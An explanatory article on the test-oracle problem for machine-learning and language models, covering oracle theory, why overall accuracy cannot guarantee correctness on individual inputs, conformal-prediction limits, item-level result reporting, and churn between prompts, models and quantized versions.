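# Test oracles for machine-learning models: why overall performance scores cannot replace checks on individual inputs

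## What a test oracle is and why learned models lack one

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that determines whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Every test needs one, because running a program only produces an output, which a person or another program must then judge. This is easy for much ordinary software, but often difficult or impossible for machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers then usually rely on an overall score, such as accuracy, which averages a model's results over many inputs. An overall score does not show whether the model's output is correct for any particular input, including a new one.

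### A sorting program and its oracle

To test a program that sorts numbers into ascending order, a tester runs it on an input, such as the list 3, 1, 2, and checks the output. The tester could write down the expected output beforehand and compare the two. A better method is to check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. This also works on a list of a million numbers that nobody has sorted by hand. The output is correct exactly when it meets both conditions. The result of the check, pass or fail, is called the oracle's verdict.

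*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the field, defines a test oracle as a function D that takes a test activity *a* (what the tester fed in and what the program did) and returns true or false. D may be undefined for some activities. The survey compares D with a "ground truth" G, a hypothetical oracle that is always right and that nobody has outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it passes is correct, so it has no misses (pass verdicts on faulty behaviour). It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it passes everything that is correct, so it raises no false alarms (fail verdicts on acceptable behaviour). The two-part sorting check is both sound and complete, unlike oracles in general.

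A small mistake can lose either one. If the tester checks the order but forgets to count, a program that returns an empty list for every input passes every time, because an empty list is never out of order. If the tester counts properly but requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before, the correct output 2, 2, 5 fails.

The order check without the count is a partial oracle. It tests a necessary condition of correctness, so a fail proves the output wrong, but a pass doesn't prove it right. Howden, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called this a "necessity oracle" in a 2008 paper and had it return either "invalid" or "unknown". For example, when a program merges two sorted files, the length of the result must equal the sum of the two lengths. (Barr and colleagues use "partial" more loosely, for an oracle that can answer for only some inputs.)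 Howden also tried such a check on a program that totals the financial transactions in each customer account. The program had a fault that appeared only when an account's last record was a non-financial one; the subtotal then ran on into the next account. Howden's oracle compared the number of totals in the output with the number of accounts that had any financial records. This exposed the fault easily and took less work than writing a second version of the program for comparison. Because the oracle didn't check the sums themselves, it would have missed a wrong sum under the right account.

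### The oracle problem

Howden seems to have coined the term as well, in a 1978 chapter called *Introduction to the Theory of Testing*. Four years later, Elaine Weyuker described what testers now call the oracle problem, in which no practical and reliable oracle exists. Weyuker's paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, concerns programs that people write to find answers they don't already know, so the tester has nothing to compare the output with. Weyuker and a colleague named Davis had proposed one remedy, the pseudo-oracle, which is a separately built program that does the same job. The tester looks for disagreements between the two programs. But Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that separate implementations can contain the same errors and then agree on a wrong answer.

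Testers can sometimes check an output without knowing the correct answer in advance. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from a Carnegie Mellon University course, illustrates the oracle problem with a test of a program that finds prime factors. The input is 15,485,863, and the expected output is left as two question marks. Few testers could work out the factors by hand, but they could check the program's answer by multiplying the returned factors together and testing each one for primality. The hardest cases are those where testers have neither a known answer nor a condition that separates right answers from wrong ones.

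Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the oracle's verdict. Almost half, 317, deal with specified oracles, which check outputs against a specification, a written condition stated independently of the program. For example, an early system named DAISTS let programmers write equations about a stack, a pile of items from which the last one added is the first removed. Adding an item and then removing it must leave the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. DAISTS ran the equation and the program's own functions on the same data, and a disagreement meant a fault in one or the other. Specifications make strong oracles, but most projects do not have them, and an abstract condition can be hard to match to a program's concrete output.

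When there is no specification, testers derive an oracle from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, a pseudo-oracle, or known relations between the outputs for different inputs (metamorphic relations). Barr and colleagues count 245 publications on these derived oracles. A derived oracle may itself be wrong. For example, the tool Daikon observes a program as it runs and proposes conditions that held every time. People then have to discard the spurious ones, and in one study of Java programs they misjudged half of the incorrect conditions.

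Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, need no knowledge of the program's purpose, because a crash, a deadlock or a memory leak is nearly always a fault. They miss nearly all other faults, such as a sorting program that returns its input unchanged. The remaining 56 publications concern cases where a person has to judge the output. Much of that work tries to give the person fewer and shorter tests, or to make the tests easier to judge. One group found that people judged test inputs faster and more accurately when the strings resembled real language than when they were arbitrary characters. Two people can disagree about the same output, which makes it hard to treat human judgement as correct by definition, although Barr and colleagues remark that one could, philosophically, do so.

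### Why training makes the problem worse

Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) contrasts two functions. One computes a taxpayer's deductions from income and expenses, and its description refers to the relevant part of the US tax code, so a developer who doubts an output can look up the rule. The other returns the words spoken in an audio file. Its description states that purpose, but not how sounds map to words or how many errors a transcript may contain and still count as correct. Developers train a model because no one can write that mapping down, so they also have no independent rule to test the model against. Kästner argues that they can only ask whether it works well enough on average, on some test data or within a particular product. Marijan and Gotlieb add that training infers a model's logic from data, so a fault may lie in the data even when every line of code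 is right.

The Carnegie Mellon slides list possible oracles for a model that looks for cancer in medical images. Experts could write down the right answer for each image, but that would be too expensive at scale. There is no specification, and usually no other model known to be correct. The slides put only question marks next to crash checks and hand-written assertions. A crash check is possible, but a classifier that answers "no cancer" for every image would pass it.

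Kästner concedes that full, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have always worked from vague ones, so the contrast is partly one of degree. But testers can settle a dispute about a vague specification of the tax function by consulting the text behind it, and no such text exists for the pixels of a scan. Learned models lack an oracle because of the tasks people choose to train them for, rather than because they are trained. The two-part check would work unchanged on a neural network trained to sort numbers, because it uses only the input and the output. Even the tasks without an oracle often have a right answer. A patient either has a tumour or does not, and a biopsy may show which, but the tester has no easy way to get that answer from the image without using the model.

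In supervised learning, developers train a model on inputs labelled with the answers they treat as correct. They hold back part of the dataset as a test set, to see how the model does on inputs it was not trained on. The label of each test input serves as an oracle, because developers can check the model's output by comparing it with the label. For this reason, Liem and Panichella (2020) write in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that during training and evaluation "one could argue there is no oracle problem", but that it "re-emerges" on unseen data outside the dataset.

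The 2012 ImageNet challenge, long a standard benchmark for image recognition, provided labels for more than 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each label names one of a thousand categories. A new photograph has no label, and the dataset contains no rule for working one out. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, the oracle D is defined only on the labelled images, so it does not cover the new images that people use the model to classify.

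Liem and Panichella note that the tester of an ordinary program can write the oracle before or after the program exists, and need not be the programmer. A supervised model, however, cannot exist until the data is labelled, so the model and its oracle both come from the labels. A labelling mistake can therefore enter both the model and the test that should expose it.

### What language models add

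Large language models often leave developers without even the labels. Many teams take a model that another company has already trained and add a few examples or documents of their own. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) observes that a team that needed no labelled data for training usually has none for testing. Collecting it afterwards is seldom practical, since failures can be sparse and, according to Terragni, real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs.

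A label also assumes that there is one right answer. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the most common automated test, which checks whether the actual output equals the expected one, is unreliable when many different texts would be acceptable. The same problem arises when a program sorts customer records by surname and two customers are named Smith. Either order is acceptable, but a test that compares the output with one stored list raises a false alarm on the other order. For sorted records, the tester can check order and counts instead, but a summary of a report has no equivalent check. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring how close the output is in meaning to a stored answer, which requires somebody to choose a threshold, or asking another language model to score it, which requires watching the scorer for bias and inconsistency. The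 right answer can also depend on the reader. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) give the example of a product manager and a technical lead, for whom different answers to the same query may be right.

Testers of ordinary software group inputs that a program should treat alike and try one from each group. For a function that returns the day after a given date, the groups might be leap years and months of 28, 30 or 31 days. This method is less reliable for language models, which may respond differently to inputs that should be equivalent. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrases, formatting changes and minor word edits among the things that can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A correct answer to one phrasing of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another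 phrasing correctly.

The same prompt can also produce different outputs. Language models commonly choose each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero ought to remove the randomness, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that slight differences can remain because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. One developer quoted in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), a study of how people test software built on these models, found unit tests (small automated tests of single components) ineffective for this reason. Huo and colleagues describe tests that pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system. The developer then has to work out whether a real defect, random sampling or the environment caused the failure.

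An oracle can still work when a program's output varies between runs. A sorting program could put the two Smiths in a different order on every run, and the check of order and counts would rightly pass each time. But each verdict covers only the output of one run, so another run on the same input needs its own verdict. In the words of Huo and colleagues, correctness in such systems is often "distributional rather than point-valued".

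### A verdict and an estimate

"Testing a model" can therefore mean two things. Marijan and Gotlieb trace the ambiguity to two research communities: machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate its accuracy, while software testers test a system to find out whether it behaves correctly. A verdict is a judgment of whether one output, such as a transcript, or one group of related outputs is right. An estimate is a measure of how often a model's outputs are right across a population of inputs of a certain kind. Developers get the estimate by counting verdicts, but the count doesn't show which outputs passed.

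An oracle's verdict is easy to confuse with an overall performance score when the verdict is a number. Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A value of 0.9 expresses how likely one particular piece of behaviour is to be acceptable, not an accuracy of 90% across many inputs.

A model can meet its accuracy target and still give a wrong output. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) remarks that, because developers validate models with measures such as accuracy, one unexpected output does not necessarily mean a bug. That is reasonable for a developer who expected some errors, but the output may still be wrong, and the average doesn't help the person who receives it. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a model receives 100 differently worded requests for the same function,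 such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and at least 95% of the programs it writes should work. We can check whether any one of those programs sorted a given list correctly by checking that the result is in order and contains each element as many times as the original. The 95% target applies only to the whole batch, so a batch with five broken programs still meets it.

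## What an overall score can say about a single input

Accuracy, the most common overall score, is an average of verdicts. Write c(x) = 1 if a model's output for the input x is correct, and c(x) = 0 if it is wrong. For test inputs x₁ to xₙ,

accuracy = [c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)] / n.

A model that answers 970 of 1,000 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 97%. This figure doesn't identify the 30 questions it got wrong, because about 10⁵⁷ different sets of 30 questions would give the same accuracy.

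For a model whose output varies between runs, c(x) can stand for the share of runs in which the output for x is correct. The average of c(x) also does not show whether errors occur at random or always on the same inputs. One model might be right in 97% of runs on every question, while another is always right on 970 of 1,000 questions and always wrong on the other 30. A user who gets a wrong answer from the first model will probably get a right one by asking again, but asking the second model again will not help.

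### How badly a small group can do

Knowing the average does put a limit on how often a model fails within a group of inputs, but for small groups the limit is weak. Let e be the overall error rate, d the share of all inputs that belong to the group, and g the error rate inside the group. Errors inside the group make up d × g of all inputs, and this cannot exceed e. So g ≤ e/d, and since no error rate exceeds 1,

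g ≤ min(1, e/d).

The group reaches this limit when all of the model's errors fall inside it. For a model with 97% accuracy, the limits are:

| Group's share of all inputs | Highest possible error rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% or less | 100% |

A model with 97% accuracy can be wrong every time on a group that makes up 3% of inputs. Raising accuracy to 99.9% shrinks that group to one input in a thousand. A single input usually makes up a far smaller share than that, so even 99.9% accuracy doesn't rule out the model being wrong on it every time.

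Errors do concentrate in practice, though usually less than the worst case allows. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depends on whose faces are in the test set. Burnell and colleagues point out that testing the system only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy sharply without changing its ability.

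### What a clean test run proves

A model that passes all n tests may still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. If the tester drew the test inputs independently and at random, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Passing all n tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than this, the model would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

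For runs with some failures, a similar bound is the highest failure rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer. For 30 errors in 1,000 tests, it is about 4%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that researchers have found this simple estimate from held-out data "surprisingly difficult to beat", but adds that it is "not example conditional at all", meaning that it gives the same figure for every input.

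The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and that nobody used the tests to adjust the model. Suppose the model always fails on a type of input that makes up one in a thousand inputs. There is only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 random tests include none of that type, but if that happens, the tests could find no failures. If the type later grows to a tenth of all inputs, the failure rate rises to at least 10%, even though the model hasn't changed and the test result was valid at the time.

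### The doctor and the patient

Much of the theory on moving from averages to individuals concerns conformal prediction, a method that Vovk and others introduced in 1999. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that has a fixed chance, say 95%, of containing the true one. This chance is called coverage. If every set holds only the model's one answer, coverage equals accuracy, because each set contains the true answer exactly when the model is right.

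A model might predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the most common version of the method, the developer sets aside 99 patients whose data was not used in training and measures the size of the model's error for each. The developer ranks these errors from smallest to largest and picks the 95th, which might be 6 mmHg. For a new patient, the method returns the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This works for any model, but a less accurate one gives wider intervals.

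Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who uses such intervals to tell a patient, based on age, family history and symptoms, to expect a fall of 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements are right 95% of the time, which could mean either of two things. In what follows, X denotes the patient's details, Y the true outcome, C(X) the interval and α the permitted error rate, here 5%.

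- Marginal coverage means that P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where the probability is an average over all patients who might arrive.
- Conditional coverage means that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x, so the 95% applies to each patient separately.

Conformal prediction gives marginal coverage, meaning that its guarantee holds on average over all inputs. A doctor whose statements have 95% marginal coverage could be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the statements to older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%. Barber and colleagues remark that a very precise prediction for somebody else is no comfort to a patient who got bad information. Accuracy on a test set is marginal in the same sense.

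### Why no method can cover every patient

The patient wants conditional coverage, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this for predictions of numbers in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk proved a version that includes classification. Both results concern methods that learn from a finite number of examples and have conditional coverage of 1 − α whatever the distribution of the data. They apply at almost every input x that is not an "atom", which is an input with a positive probability of recurring exactly. Vovk's version shows that, at almost every non-atom x, a method for predicting numbers must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. A classification method must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, however absurd the label is.

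With a thousand categories, as in the ImageNet challenge, and 95% coverage, the set must contain at least 950 labels on average. An ordinary classifier returns only one label, so by the same theorem, the highest chance of being correct that it can guarantee for every input is 1 in 1,000, the same as a random guess.

The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that a method has learned from 10,000 labelled scans, and that for some range of scans it leaves the label "cancer" out of its set more often than α allows. Within that range there is a patch so small that 10,000 random scans will almost certainly include none from it. The second world is identical except that every scan in this patch shows cancer. Training data from the two worlds would almost certainly look the same, so the method would leave out "cancer" about as often in both. In the second world, leaving it out is an error for every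 scan in the patch, so the method fails there more often than α allows. It therefore lacks conditional coverage in that world, and the guarantee had to hold in all worlds. The same argument works for any other label. When the method predicts a number, the second world spreads the true values in the patch over an enormous range, so that no interval of fixed length would catch them. Barber and colleagues describe the difficulty as the possibility of a discontinuity at x. Without further assumptions, the examples around x cannot rule out a jump exactly there.

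*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives the limit by analyzing how small the prediction sets can be at a single point.

A doctor might settle for a weaker guarantee that holds for every sizeable group but not for each individual. Barber and colleagues consider 95% coverage, or an error rate of at most α = 5%, in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients. A crude way to get this uses the same algebra as the subgroup bound. If the overall error rate is at most α × δ, no such group can have an error rate above α. To get 95% coverage in every group of 10% or more of patients, the doctor would need intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage.

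The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that one can do essentially no better than this crude method when the inputs have no atoms. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that intervals with marginal coverage q could have if one knew the distribution. Then the average length of intervals that protect every such group is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

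Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length the crude method needs. Lower values of c correspond to a variant that returns an empty set for some patients at random. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, the minimum is at c = 1. Protecting groups of 10% then makes the intervals 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals, and protecting groups of 1% makes them 78% longer. The extra length is unnecessary here, because the ordinary intervals already give every patient 95% coverage. A method without assumptions still has to include it, because nobody can prove from the sample that the spread is the same for everyone.

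### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

One could also try to estimate, for each input, the probability that the model's answer is right, instead of covering the true answer. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied this problem for any label with two values, which could be "correct" and "wrong". The aim is an interval that contains the true probability for, say, 95% of new inputs. Although this guarantee is only marginal, the average length of the intervals has a lower limit that doesn't fall as the sample grows, provided that no single input has positive probability.

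The lower limit on the interval's average length depends on the true probabilities of a correct answer. For a model that is right 97% of the time on every input, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probability is 50% for every input, the length is at least 0.95, and the interval rules out almost nothing. The sample contains only one outcome for each input, so the data look the same whether every input has a 50% chance of a correct answer or a random half of the inputs always get a correct answer and the rest never do. A valid interval has to allow for both possibilities. The limit falls to zero when every true probability is 0 or 1, but even then the coverage is still an average over inputs.

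### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution, rest on a finite number of examples, and apply to inputs that almost never recur. They don't show that a model is likely to be wrong on any particular input, or that it's impossible to find out whether it is. Several methods avoid these limits, but each has drawbacks.

If the same input turns up often, a method can ignore all other inputs and count what happened on that one, as Vovk notes. A developer can create such repeats for a language model by running one prompt 300 times. If every output is correct, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate on that prompt to about 1%. The developer needs an oracle to judge the 300 outputs, however, and learns nothing about the next prompt. (Strictly speaking, there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so some of them must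 be atoms. But the two-worlds argument works almost as well for an image so rare that the training data is unlikely to include it.)

Another way is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Lei and Wasserman built a method that divides the inputs into small cells, and proved that its conditional coverage becomes accurate as the data grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. This may take a lot of data. Barber cites a standard result that the error in estimating a label's probability from nearby examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Less additional data is needed if the inputs vary in only a few ways, as images may do. The assumption is doubtful for language models, whose answers can change when somebody rewords or reformats a question.

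Developers can also choose a few groups in advance and calibrate the method separately for each. Vovk tried this on 4,601 messages, with conformal sets designed to miss the true label 5% of the time. When the method was calibrated on all the messages together, the average error rate over eight random splits was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. With separate calibration, the rates were 5.10% for ordinary email and 5.15% for spam. Vovk advises against letting a typical group shrink much below 100 calibration examples. Ten yes-or-no features would define 1,024 groups, which would take more than 100,000 labelled examples with 100 in each group. The guarantee within each group is still an average, so a 24-year-old man would get the figure for all men under 25.

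Choosing the groups in advance matters because protecting them gets harder as their variety grows. Barber and colleagues measure this variety by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split up in every possible way. They give a method that works well when this number is small compared with the amount of data. But under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, protecting every "ball" of similar patients is as hard as protecting every group when there are more than twice as many features as examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, traces the use of fixed bins and groups back to early work on conformal prediction and describes extensions to overlapping groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, a 2026 paper, mentions a more general option, which is to require coverage to reach its target on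 average under a chosen weighting of the inputs. A group is the special case where inputs inside it have weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, ask for good coverage in most neighbourhoods instead of all. Ordinary marginal coverage limits only an average error rate. Lee and Ren pick a neighbourhood at random, call its error rate r, and limit the average of rᵏ to αᵏ, where k is 2 or more. This penalises high local error rates more heavily. The chance of picking a neighbourhood with an error rate of ε or more is then at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 10%, the chance of an error rate of 20% or more is at most 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3, compared with 50% for k = 1.

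Estimating the average of r² would normally require two outcomes for the same input. Lee and Ren avoid this by assigning a pair of examples to each random neighbourhood and checking whether both examples lie in it and the model failed on both. The guarantee is exact for any distribution, except for a scaling factor that they estimate from data. The model can still perform badly in a minority of neighbourhoods, and it can perform worse on a single input than in the surrounding neighbourhood.

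Finally, the theorems limit only what one can infer about an input from other examples, so they don't apply to checking the output itself. The two-part check on a sorting program from the previous section gives a correct verdict on a list nobody has seen before, and it needs no assumption about the distribution of lists.

### The score as a betting rate

Overall scores are useful for the many decisions that don't concern a single known input. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if a model with 97% accuracy is right about the next input. If that input is drawn at random from the same distribution as the tests, and nobody has seen it yet, 97 cents is a fair price for the ticket, apart from sampling error in the score. A hospital that runs 10,000 scans a month through the model can expect about 300 errors. If all errors are equally serious, the hospital can plan for them without knowing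 which scans they will affect. A buyer choosing between two models for the same stream of inputs can likewise pick the one with the higher score. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that overall scores are convenient for such comparisons.

A model's overall accuracy gives the probability that it is right on a single input only if nothing is known that distinguishes that input from the others. Suppose that a model is right on 97% of scans, and that the 3% it gets wrong are all the scans from one old scanner. Once the scanner is known, the probability of a correct result is zero for a scan from the old scanner and 100% for any other scan. The 97% figure is then wrong for every individual scan, although it is right for all the scans together. A doctor deciding whether to trust the result for one patient can see that patient's scan. The overall score is a reasonable starting point if the doctor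 knows nothing else, but any relevant detail can change the probability. The model's own confidence, or a second model trained to predict its errors, may give a better estimate for each input, though these estimates have errors too.

Budgeting also requires that the mix of inputs stay the same. If the hospital buys more of the old scanners, the number of errors will rise above 300. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital needs an average weighted by harm instead of plain accuracy. Vovk gives the example of a spam filter, for which losing a real email is much worse than letting some spam through.

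Overall scores can mislead even when they are used only to choose between two options. Burnell and colleagues cite a breast-screening system that did better overall than six human radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that looked only at the scores might replace the radiologists, but the individual results are a reason to use both. Two models with equal scores can also fail on different inputs.

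### Publishing the result for each test item

Testers have the individual results at the moment they calculate a score, but they rarely publish them. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their evaluation results. They call for four changes:

- break scores down by features that are likely to affect performance
- design benchmarks that vary those features systematically
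- publish the result of every system on every test item
- publish the labels and other details of each item

One vision system sorted images into categories such as "ship" and "horse" very accurately. Inspection showed that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. The accuracy figure did not reveal this.

Burnell and colleagues note that breaking down results by feature requires someone to annotate the items, and that small groups can show patterns by chance. They recommend choosing the features beforehand where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. Even a group of 20 test items with no errors is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

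Jiang, Zhang and colleagues make the same argument in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). They built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each entry includes the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score.

They also analyzed MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. For each of 567 items, they calculated the correlation between 66 models' results on that item and their scores on all the others. On a good item, strong models do better than weak ones, so the correlation is high. It was 0.84 for one item, but close to zero or negative for others, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items. An ambiguous question or a wrong label could cause this.

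Jiang and colleagues also examined deduction puzzles from a benchmark called bAbI. A typical puzzle states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and asks what Jessica is afraid of. When they grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Part of the difference between models apparently came from a tendency to name particular animals rather than from skill at deduction, perhaps because wolves are a common-sense thing to fear. A single accuracy figure for the puzzles would not show this.

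Item-level records restore c(x) for the inputs in the test set. A user can look up cases that resemble their own, which may be more informative than the overall score. But a new input has no record, and predicting its c(x) from similar inputs is subject to the limits described above.

Jiang and colleagues answer two objections to publishing test items and model responses. The first is that published items can leak into training data, which would inflate later scores. They reply that a public record also helps developers filter the items out and helps outsiders detect leaks, and that testers can hold some items back or release them after a delay. A public record cannot stop a developer from deliberately training on published items, so holding items back and delaying release matter most. The second objection is that publishing takes extra work. The model has already produced the responses,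 so most of the work is converting, checking and uploading them, although a shared archive also needs people to maintain it.

Published benchmark scores often lack the detail needed to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its tool traces a headline figure, such as GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, to the specific subset of problems and scoring rule behind it. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time.

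## Equal scores with different right and wrong answers

Two sets of answers to the same test can have the same accuracy and still differ on many questions. Suppose that a developer replaces a model or rewords its prompt, and runs the same test set before and after. The items whose correctness changes fall into two groups:

- recoveries, R, which were wrong before and are right now
- regressions, G, which were right before and are wrong now (researchers also call these negative flips)

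The net change is |R| − |G|. Dividing it by the number of test items gives the change in accuracy, so comparing the two accuracy scores gives only this difference. Churn is |R| + |G|, the total number of items whose correctness changes. If the old and new versions each make 30 errors on 1,000 questions, the net change is zero, but churn can range from zero, if both versions fail on the same questions, to 60, if they have no errors in common.

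### A prompt revision that changed 17 results out of 49

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted recoveries and regressions while one language model rewrote another's prompts. One task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay in a US court, which roughly means that it was made out of court and is offered as proof of what it asserts. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and GPT-5 revised the prompt up to three times. GPT-5 received the results on 25 working items and 25 validation items, but not on the 49 test items.

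The original prompt gave 35 right answers on the test items and the revised prompt gave 34:

| | Right with revised prompt | Wrong with revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with original prompt | 26 | 9 |
| Wrong with original prompt | 8 | 6 |

Test accuracy fell from 71.4% with the old prompt to 69.4% with the new one, a net loss of one item. But 17 answers, or 35% of the test set, changed between right and wrong, and the new prompt failed on about a quarter of the questions that the old one got right. On the validation items, accuracy rose from 68% to 80%.

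GPT-5 expanded a one-sentence task description into a six-step procedure for GPT-4.1 Mini to follow. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the test set, however, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly answered seven items it had previously missed but missed six it had previously answered correctly, a net gain of one. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of items that changed between right and wrong was at least five times the net change. But on a task about removing private details from requests, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten items and lost none.

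Churn also affects how strongly a net change supports one prompt over another. If two prompts are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a recovery as a regression. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, uses this idea. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini had 31 recoveries and 23 regressions. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the net gain of eight is weak evidence that the new prompt is better. Ten recoveries with no regressions, or the reverse, would happen by chance only about once in 500 times.

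### Models with nearly the same accuracy

Churn can be just as large between two candidate models. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models of almost equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. Their smallest example has 100 data points, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The correct prediction is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four linear classifiers reach this limit of 75% accuracy, and each fails on a different combination. Any two of them therefore disagree on 50 points, and every point gets a wrong prediction from one of the four.

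Marx and colleagues define two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the best model has error rate e and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, they disagree on at most 2e + ε of the cases. This upper limit on discrepancy falls as the best model becomes more accurate.

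Marx and colleagues applied this to predicting who would be arrested again, using COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. The best linear classifier had an error rate of 32.7% on the 80% of the data used to fit it. Among classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, they found one that disagreed with the best classifier on 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these classifiers was used. The best classifier predicted that one particular person would be arrested again, while another classifier with the same error rate, to one decimal place, predicted the opposite.

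These figures come from a deliberate search for the models whose predictions differ most. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 classifiers with different settings, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. The search shows how much predictions can vary among models with similar scores, but the simpler method is closer to what a developer would run into by accident.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The 50 differed only in the random numbers that set the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two networks had accuracies statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for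 one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound, so the diagnosis for those patients could depend on the random starting weights.

That comparison needs some care, because an image counts as unstable if even one network out of 50 gives a different answer from the rest, and the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. The main test for differences in accuracy was also conservative. McNemar's test, which compares networks image by image, found more differences, especially on the abdominal CT scans.

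### Compressed models

Developers can make a language model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared original and quantized versions of the Llama 2 and Yi models on seven benchmarks. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but as many as 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

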